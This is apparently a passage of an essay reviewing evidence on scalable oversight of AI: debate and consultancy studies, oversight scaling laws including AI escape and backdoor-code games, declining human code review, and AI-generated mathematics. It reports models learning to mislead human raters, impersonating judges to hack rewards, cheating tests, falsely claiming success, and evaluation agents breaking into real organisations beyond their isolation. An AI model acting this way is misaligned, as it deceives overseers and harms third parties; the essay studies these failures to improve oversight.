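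In the hidden-story trials, the judge lacks information because he hasn't read the story, but he may reason as well as the debaters do. One certified quotation may be all he needs. If a debater quotes a line in which the butler hands over the key, the judge can work out the rest. By contrast, a club player judging a quiet move by Stockfish can see the whole board and still not know what matters. The trials are therefore good evidence that debate brings out facts a judge lacks, but weaker evidence that it helps him follow reasoning beyond his own.

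### Debate before 507 people

In a 2026 study with 507 human participants, Carro and colleagues wrote questions about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, instead of using hidden texts. The participants were not experts in these subjects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as both debaters and the consultant.

One topic was supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether people had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements about the 1970s, either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, or that it funded research into such flights but decided they were not viable. The second is false, but someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will naturally prefer it. After reading three rounds of debate, participants chose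 again.

About half the participants in each experiment held the right general belief and half the wrong one. People reported beliefs they already held, and where one group was too large, the researchers dropped some of its responses at random. The researchers assigned beliefs to AI judges, mainly by telling a model which view to hold. Including judges who started out right and judges who started out wrong let the researchers count how often a debate corrected a mistake and how often it led a judge to abandon a correct view.

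| Procedure | Who decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Participants who read a debate mostly switched toward the right answer. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. Consultancy participants switched in both directions at about the same rate, as one would expect if they were following a consultant who was wrong half the time. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, more than it did after a debate, although their answers got slightly worse.

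Even so, 57.6% is a modest result when there are only two answers. It means 53 of 92 people answered correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Much of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong general belief. They began at 20% because the researchers had written false statements to fit that belief, and they ended at 44%, still worse than guessing. Accuracy was only nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

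The voting results look better, but the votes were simulated. The researchers took people who had read the same debate, put them into groups of three afterwards and worked out how each group would have voted. Giving more weight to confident judges changed the outcome for only two more groups out of 72. Confidence was still somewhat informative, as individual judges' accuracy after a debate was 61% overall and 74% among those who reported a confidence of at least 75. A supervisor could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, as long as the system he is supervising hasn't learned to make him confident.

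In one experiment, letting judges discuss the question in small groups for up to ten minutes after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This fits the earlier point that a group is useful only if its members make different mistakes, since people who discuss a question may start making the same ones.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Without a planted belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%. Discussion among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did some harm. A judge that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, but one that was alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. When the panel combined different models instructed to adopt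 different personas, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them new information. The AI judges had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so they had less to gain. The study's task was also easier than the supervisor's problem in one respect, because the right answer was a single fact that someone could look up, although no outside expert checked the statements.

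### When a critic is worth listening to

Forcing an AI system to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong makes consultancy look worse than ordinary advice. If an adviser argues for its own answer and is right 80% of the time, a judge who always trusts it will also be right 80% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debate version, a second system said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct.

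They tested five pairs of debater and judge and scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges mostly stopped approving wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

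Debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was only about as good as the judge. These judges also did less checking once a critic had objected, and summarised the objection as if it were testimony. Human supervisors may be tempted to do the same when they read an expert's objection.

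Encouragingly, debate helped even some weak judges. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the debater it was judging, solved 62.5%. Debate still improved Flash's verdicts by 14 points, which supports Christiano's view that a judge can check work it couldn't have done. But *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers, reports that debate helps only when the judge is above some minimum level of ability.

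The critic's first objection provided nearly all of the benefit, and later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If that holds for human judges too, a supervisor with limited time would do better to get one independent criticism each for many answers than to hold long debates about a few.

### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly a supervisor's judgment fails as the supervised system gets stronger. They used games between AI models of different strengths, in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. They gave every model separate Elo ratings for the two roles, and measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

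They then used the results to estimate how well a trusted model could supervise one rated 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out a secret killer in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
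| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked an answer at random would succeed half the time. A player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win, so their much lower success rates are not directly comparable with debate's.

These figures are also estimates from straight lines fitted to the ratings, not counts of observed games, and they assume that both sides keep improving at the same rate. The estimates allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so if a 400-point gap were split into two 200-point steps and each check worked 70% of the time, the whole chain would work 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps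 for each game, so their estimates already include any benefit from extra stages.

The individual games are more informative than the overall figures. In debate, better judges did better on most sets of questions, while better debaters were no more able to defeat them. The results in Backdoor Code are worrying because general ability helped the attacker much more than it helped the Guard. Stronger attackers had this advantage because they were better programmers and more often wrote a hidden change that worked. Their working changes were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

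Engels and colleagues describe several ways the games are too easy or too artificial. Many of the hidden changes would have been obvious to a person. In the wargame, models described what they would do over five simulated months, and another model decided whether the escape worked. A model can describe a clever way to manipulate its guards without being able to carry it out. No people played the games, so the results don't show how quickly human supervision gets worse.

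### Training for a judge's approval

In the experiments so far, the system didn't learn from the judge. But developers often use judges to train systems, which gives the system many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces answers, people rate them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people rated highly.

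In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to earn human approval on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. People approved more of the models' answers after the training than before it, but the answers were not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone, but producing convincing answers was one way to earn approval.

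Because of the time limit, this experiment tests hurried checking more than what people could do with several hours. Still, many real reviewers are in a hurry, and the finding matters for any test of supervision that uses a model not yet trained on its reviewers' ratings. People might check that model's work quite well, then do worse after such training has changed it.

Later experiments have mostly used AI judges, which can rate far more answers than people can. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to win debates about stories the judge could not see. AI judges were more accurate when they heard the trained debaters. The researchers found no such benefit from training a "consultant", a model that tries to persuade the judge without an opponent.

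In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash long training on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used to find out when it was wrong.

With no critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards rose while the accuracy of its answers fell. It began writing comments as if it were the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its answers before training was a third complete, and in almost all of them by the 60% mark. It also used authoritative language and called problems faulty. The judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

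Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, but it stayed near that best level as training continued instead of falling. This stability is more useful than the small gain in accuracy, because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

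In preliminary tests with no limit on length, the critic wrote long attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was too impressed by length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which worked but also stopped it from explaining subtle mistakes properly.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Critics facing this judge invented quotations and made false accusations in capital letters, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply restored much of the lost accuracy. The replies also used capital letters and accused the critic, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had arguments from both sides.

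Persuading a judge of the truth seems to be hard even for a critic trained to do it. In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic only when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic could learn to recognise right and wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. So even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim, the judge may not accept the refutation.

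Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a stand-in for training that takes less compute, using 28 problems in programming, logic and formal mathematics. They had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and favoured those the judge rated highest. On the programming problems, favouring the judge's choices more strongly led to solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming and logic problems but lowered it on the mathematics problems. Choosing the most effective critic from many attempts made no clear difference, though with so few problems the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

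### AI assistants that miss the flaw

A human judge might get help from an AI assistant without holding a full debate. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw criticisms written by a model. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone and caught about as many real ones.

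An assistant that misses flaws may be worse than one that wastes the supervisor's time by inventing them, because he will trust the work more than if he had received no help. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, measured how often strong models miss flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments. They took designs from published papers and used AI to add one flaw to a copy of each. A typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the change affected 2% of the text. For example, a changed experiment might give one method more information than its rival, or train a system on its test data.

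Models then had to say which of the two designs was sounder. They saw each pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if they were right both times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got credit for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, while random guessing would score 25%. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in about 66% of individual comparisons but got both orders right for only 43% of pairs, so its verdict often depended on which design it read first.

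A supervisor usually has one proposal to judge and no unflawed version to compare it with. In a much more realistic version of the task, the models had to score each design separately. Opus 5, the best model in the test, scored the sound design higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Many of the errors look like those of a busy human reviewer. Models preferred a flawed design because it gave more detail or followed common practice. One model praised a design for admitting that some information leaked into the experiment, when that leak was the flaw. Models often noticed the flaw but failed to see that it outweighed everything else. They did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw and asked them to find it, much as people do better at some reasoning puzzles when they look for a violation. A supervisor could therefore ask an assistant for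 the worst flaw in a plan instead of whether the plan is good, though an assistant told to find a flaw may invent one.

The scores need some allowance for mistakes in the test itself. Ebadian and colleagues estimate, from a sample checked by graduate-level reviewers, that 86% of the pairs really contain a consequential flaw. They did not measure how well people do without help, so the results can't show whether the models are better or worse than human judges. The test was also easier for the models because each pair had only one added flaw and no one defended it to the judge.

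### When people have the final say

Many plans for supervision leave the final decision to a person who has seen the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of such human-AI teams covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of the AI systems in those experiments are weak by current standards.

AI help improved people's results by about 0.64 standard deviations, but people and AI together did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The teams fell short mainly on tasks that involved choosing between options, and they made gains on tasks that involved creating something. Teams tended to outperform both members when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

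A supervisor who hopes to improve a superior system's decisions by overruling some of them has to know when he is right and the system is wrong, as must the human partner of a strong chess engine. The average person in these experiments was not good enough at judging this.

However, a supervisor who makes 1,000 routine decisions slightly worse but prevents one disaster could be well worth having, even though an average across the decisions might make the supervision look harmful. The supervisor would have to recognise the disaster in time. The meta-analysis can't show whether people can do this, because it measures how often people and systems got ordinary tasks right.

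### Small gaps and short plans

Few of these experiments used a system much stronger than its judge. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone, while the trained model's accuracy peaked at about 75%. In the hidden-story debates, the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. Some of the logic debates had a much wider gap between debater and judge, but the judges were AI models. Carro and colleagues tested ordinary people against a strong model, but on questions that a specialist could settle by looking up a fact.

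Few systems in these experiments were pursuing a long plan of their own. Debaters argued for an answer because the researchers told them to, and a debate ended after a few exchanges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tried instructing a model to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. This is reassuring about dishonesty that comes from a prompt, but a system with a lasting aim of its own might answer honestly throughout training and wait for a better opportunity to pursue that aim.

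Chess would allow a harder test at little cost, because chess engines really do play far better than human judges. A club player could approve or veto each move of an engine playing on his behalf. In some games, without his knowledge, the engine would try to lose by move 60 without making him suspicious. Researchers could vary the engine's strength, give some players a critic and others more time, and count the sabotage players missed and the good moves they vetoed.

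## Human review of AI work in use

In the supervision experiments, researchers knew the right answers and could count a judge's mistakes. Reviewers at work usually have no answer key, so the evidence is what they approved, which approvals they later withdrew, and how closely they looked. Reviewers may approve bad work because they can't understand it, because there is too much of it, or because they didn't read it carefully when they could have. Writers like Yudkowsky mainly fear that reviewers won't understand the work, but reviewers can also run out of time or attention, even when the AI system is no cleverer than they are.

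### Code that fewer people read

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request. A colleague reviews it and, if it looks sound, merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

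| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months, when about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as written by AI. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. In a stricter comparison between colleagues in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output about one and a half times.

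The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through. In the week or two after an AI-written change, authors were also not noticeably more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature.

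This is reassuring only up to a point, because people can revert only the faults they notice:

share reverted = share faulty × share of faults that someone notices and undoes.

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert one fault in five, so they revert 2% of all changes. If AI doubles the faulty share to 20% but developers notice and revert only one fault in ten, they still revert 2%. A flat revert rate therefore fits equally well with sound work and with twice as many faults, most of them unnoticed.

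If a change crashes the company's website, customers will complain no matter how little anyone reviewed the code, so a flat revert rate is fairly good evidence that obvious faults like this did not become more common. But a weakness that could let an intruder in may do no visible harm for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such defects, and claim only to have found no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

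The study mainly tests volume and attention. When people did review AI-written pull requests, they wrote about 9% more comments than on similar pull requests written without AI, and took about 20% longer to merge them. But nobody asked the reviewers to explain the code they approved, so we can't tell how well they understood it.

### Who gets a closer look

Reviewers may be more careful when they know a machine produced the work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares five AI agents that submit their own pull requests. Four of them received more comments on average than human programmers did, although people merged the agents' work faster.

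People seem to review work less closely when a human contributor has used AI to make it. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI help. Contributors with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than core members, whereas they got more when the work was purely human. A person's name on a change may reassure reviewers who would have checked the same change from an AI.

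*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* includes a larger count, from AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by the end of that period, so the rate would have fallen even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. Still, the lower rate shows that each line gets less attention, which is a problem if the number of faults grows with the number of lines.

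The leading AI companies may have gone further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These self-reported figures measure who wrote the code, not who understood it. Anthropic also reports that in August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result, which the person could do without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

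People who pay too little attention to AI work can end up unable to understand it. In randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well than those who worked without it, and were worse at reading and debugging code. Someone who has learned to program this way may be unable to review a code change properly, even with plenty of time.

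### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics comes closest to offering a way round the reviewer's limits, because a proof can be easier to check than to find. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement together with its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This works even when the proof is far too long or difficult for any reader, and confident writing doesn't affect the result. People have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect, rather than whoever wrote the proof.

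Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, can be written as "for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime". If the person or AI system translating it into Lean leaves out "larger than *n*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*. Lean would correctly accept a proof of that statement, and a careless reader could think the conjecture had been proved.

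This slip is easy to see in one line of ordinary English, but a research-level statement may depend on many definitions, each of which could hide a similar slip. A reviewer also has to check that the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove, though Lean can list the proof's assumptions.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts soon complained that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, Scientific American reported. OpenAI staff had misjudged novelty before. In October 2025 they announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The mathematician who ran the list of problems replied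 that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions he had missed.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 families of related results. Some include claims of progress connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

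OpenAI withdrew three of the rest within a day, as Retraction Watch reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs and clarifying what some of them claimed or assumed. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. Either way, a little more checking found mistakes that OpenAI had missed before publishing.

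Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, about 0.4%, but this doesn't measure the error rate because nobody could have read most of them properly in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof.

Another reason for caution is that OpenAI published only some of the model's results. It had set the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If most attempts failed, even a reviewer who seldom accepts a wrong proof could accept quite a few, like the judge who rejected 99.9% of bad plans and still passed about a thousand. A correct Lean check accepts no wrong proofs, provided the formal statement is the right one.

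The manuscripts can be hard to understand as well as numerous. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Neither reaction shows that a result is wrong, because a mathematician in the same field might reject a true theorem if its proof is unreadable, and a weaker AI model might dismiss a proof it can't follow. The papers also varied in quality. Infobae quotes one mathematician who would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them, and another who noticed that the ones he looked at cited earlier work better.

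Checking even a few proofs can keep specialists busy. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. After hearing from experts, it thought at least five were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

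With a Lean proof, a mathematician can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. He is in much the same position as a chess commentator reading the engine's evaluation bar, though Lean's kernel gives him far better grounds for trusting the result. That is enough for using the theorem, but not for deciding whether the idea behind it will work on another problem.

### Research that the experts rejected

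Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that other researchers had written but not yet published. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, computing power and $3,000 to spend on running the model. An author of each original paper then graded the AI's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

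The agent did all the engineering without human help. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a huge leap. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

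The reviewers had little trouble telling that the AI's papers were bad, but the conditions for judging them were unusually good. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and each had only one paper to read. They also knew more about the subject than the AI did, so the study doesn't test how well people judge a superior system. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to have changed the verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a run on one of the questions.

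Such careful review takes a lot of expert time. If each of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts took an expert two days, all 722 would take about six working years, and no single expert knows enough to judge them all. Ordinary peer review is quicker but much less reliable, and this was true before AI systems began to write research. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

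The agent could also get help from AI reviewers. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the experts later found. But it listed them among minor complaints, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking its experiments. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and we can't tell from these results whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good paper.

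### Tasks with no clear test

Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the research on keeping later systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways.

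One such task is deciding what a safety test shows. Researchers can't safely release a powerful system to find out whether it causes a disaster, so they have to test it in simpler situations and judge how much its behaviour there reveals about its behaviour in real use. Experts can disagree about that judgement even when they agree on every test result.

Reviewers can also go wrong when they combine evidence. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. A reviewer who misjudges how much the studies have in common can therefore be far too confident, even if every study was done competently.

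Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to catch. Training AI systems on people's approval tends to leave in the errors that people overlook, as happened in Wen's experiments with texts and programs. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, one might give a test file a name that reveals to the AI under test that it is being tested, and a human reviewer might not think to check for that. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. They may also produce more studies than anyone can compare, or arguments nobody can follow.

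This argument is about what may happen, and current evidence supports only parts of it. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' documents. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their two projects, and the faults that mattered were obvious to the experts.

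People also disagree about whether we can learn from our mistakes in time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their reply is strongest if the first serious failure is also catastrophic. If weaker systems fail in similar ways first and do less damage, people will have some chance to learn.

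### Asking people to explain what they approved

Counts of reviews and comments don't show whether a reviewer understood a change or only glanced at it. *Comprehension Audits* proposes that an independent auditor choose a piece of work at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it. They would get short notice of the meeting, which would last perhaps ninety minutes, and couldn't use AI to produce their answers.

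At least one member of the team would have to understand each important part of the work. They would have to know how the system works, why the team designed it that way and what the results mean, but not why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody fully knows that. If the team couldn't show this understanding, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could.

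Auditors would not need to examine everything to find a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail and they choose *n* pieces at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. So fairly few audits could detect a general loss of understanding, but they would often miss the one badly understood change that causes an accident.

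Nobody had tried such audits when the proposal appeared, and companies might weaken them under pressure to release products. People can also understand a piece of work and still be wrong about it, as Kasparov was about a position he knew how to analyse. But explaining each step exposes the illusion of explanatory depth, and people who expect to account for a decision tend to check more carefully. Even a trial without penalties would directly measure how much reviewers understand, which the code studies did not do.

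### Agents that acted before anyone noticed

People who review code or mathematics can see the work they are judging, but AI agents can act on other computers, and the people responsible for them may learn of it only afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's incident report and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible.

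METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' records and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Based on what the agents wrote and did, METR cautiously concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Although this is an interpretation, it shows that people could make reasonable sense of the agents' behaviour once they examined the records.

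Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations going back to April. The earliest of these evaluations took place at least three months before the disclosure, though Anthropic may have known about the break-ins for some time before announcing them.

These delays are stronger evidence about monitoring than about the limits of human thought. A person who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need about 29 forty-hour weeks. But a single alert, sent when an agent first contacted a computer it had no permission to use, might be enough for that person to stop the rest. Slow discovery would be evidence of poor understanding if someone had been watching the agents and had misread what they were doing. If nobody was watching, or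 no alarm went off, the ability to think faster or with less bias would not have helped.

### Faults that nobody has found

All of these records leave out unnoticed errors. A company can count the changes it reverted and a mathematician can count the papers OpenAI withdrew, but neither can count the faults that remain. If reviewers get worse at noticing errors, the records may even look better, because fewer errors will be counted.

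One way to estimate how many faults reviewers have missed is to have two of them check the same code independently. Suppose the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If he also found half of all the faults, there are about 30, and the two reviewers together have found 25. This assumes that the faults the first reviewer found were no easier for the second to find than the rest. But a fault that is hard for one person to see is probably hard for the other too, so the true number is probably higher than 30.

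A company can also plant faults and count how many its reviewers catch. *Comprehension Audits* describes a proposal by Alan Chan and others to go further by telling an AI system to sabotage research and seeing whether the company's normal checks catch the sabotage. This would directly measure the miss rate for the kinds of fault that people think to plant, but it would reveal much less about kinds they haven't thought of.

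## Whether results from board games carry over to wider affairs

Chess engines have fixed rules, complete information about the board and the chance to play millions of practice games. A system running a company would lack these advantages, so it could outplay everyone at chess and still plan the next ten years no better than a good manager. If so, people will meet fewer strategic moves they can't understand than chess would suggest. But people also lose some advantages when they judge moves in business or politics, such as fixed rules and a result within hours.

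### Barak and Edelman's argument

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that AI systems will have much less of an advantage in long-term strategy than in shorter tasks. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a future system will far outperform today's people in many fields and may be able to carry out plans that last for years, but they doubt that this would be enough for it to take control.

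They sort work by when someone can judge it. A bridge design is short-term in their sense because others can test it before anyone builds the bridge. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it.

Barak and Edelman's first main claim is that extra skill helps little with predictions far enough ahead, because little remains that anyone can predict. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple rule for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks further ahead, until it does no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another.

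Their second claim is that people facing such a system could themselves use AI for engineering, research and defence against hackers. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If most of the benefit of AI comes from engineering, both firms get that benefit, and the all-AI firm's only advantage is what its AI chief executive adds.

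They cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests as evidence that leadership depends less on processing information. Doctors averaged 7.4, members of parliament 6.4 and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7. But in the same figures, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest firms listed. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

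The two firms also differ in how much people have to take on trust. An AI adviser recommends one decision at a time, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it will improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and benefits the company only if the company sticks to it for years. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies. They doubt that a board would trust such a system blindly.

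The adviser's reason is easier to check, but it may leave out the most important consideration. A company's directors can measure market share after a year and still not know whether the losses have left the company too weak to survive a recession.

### Objections from readers

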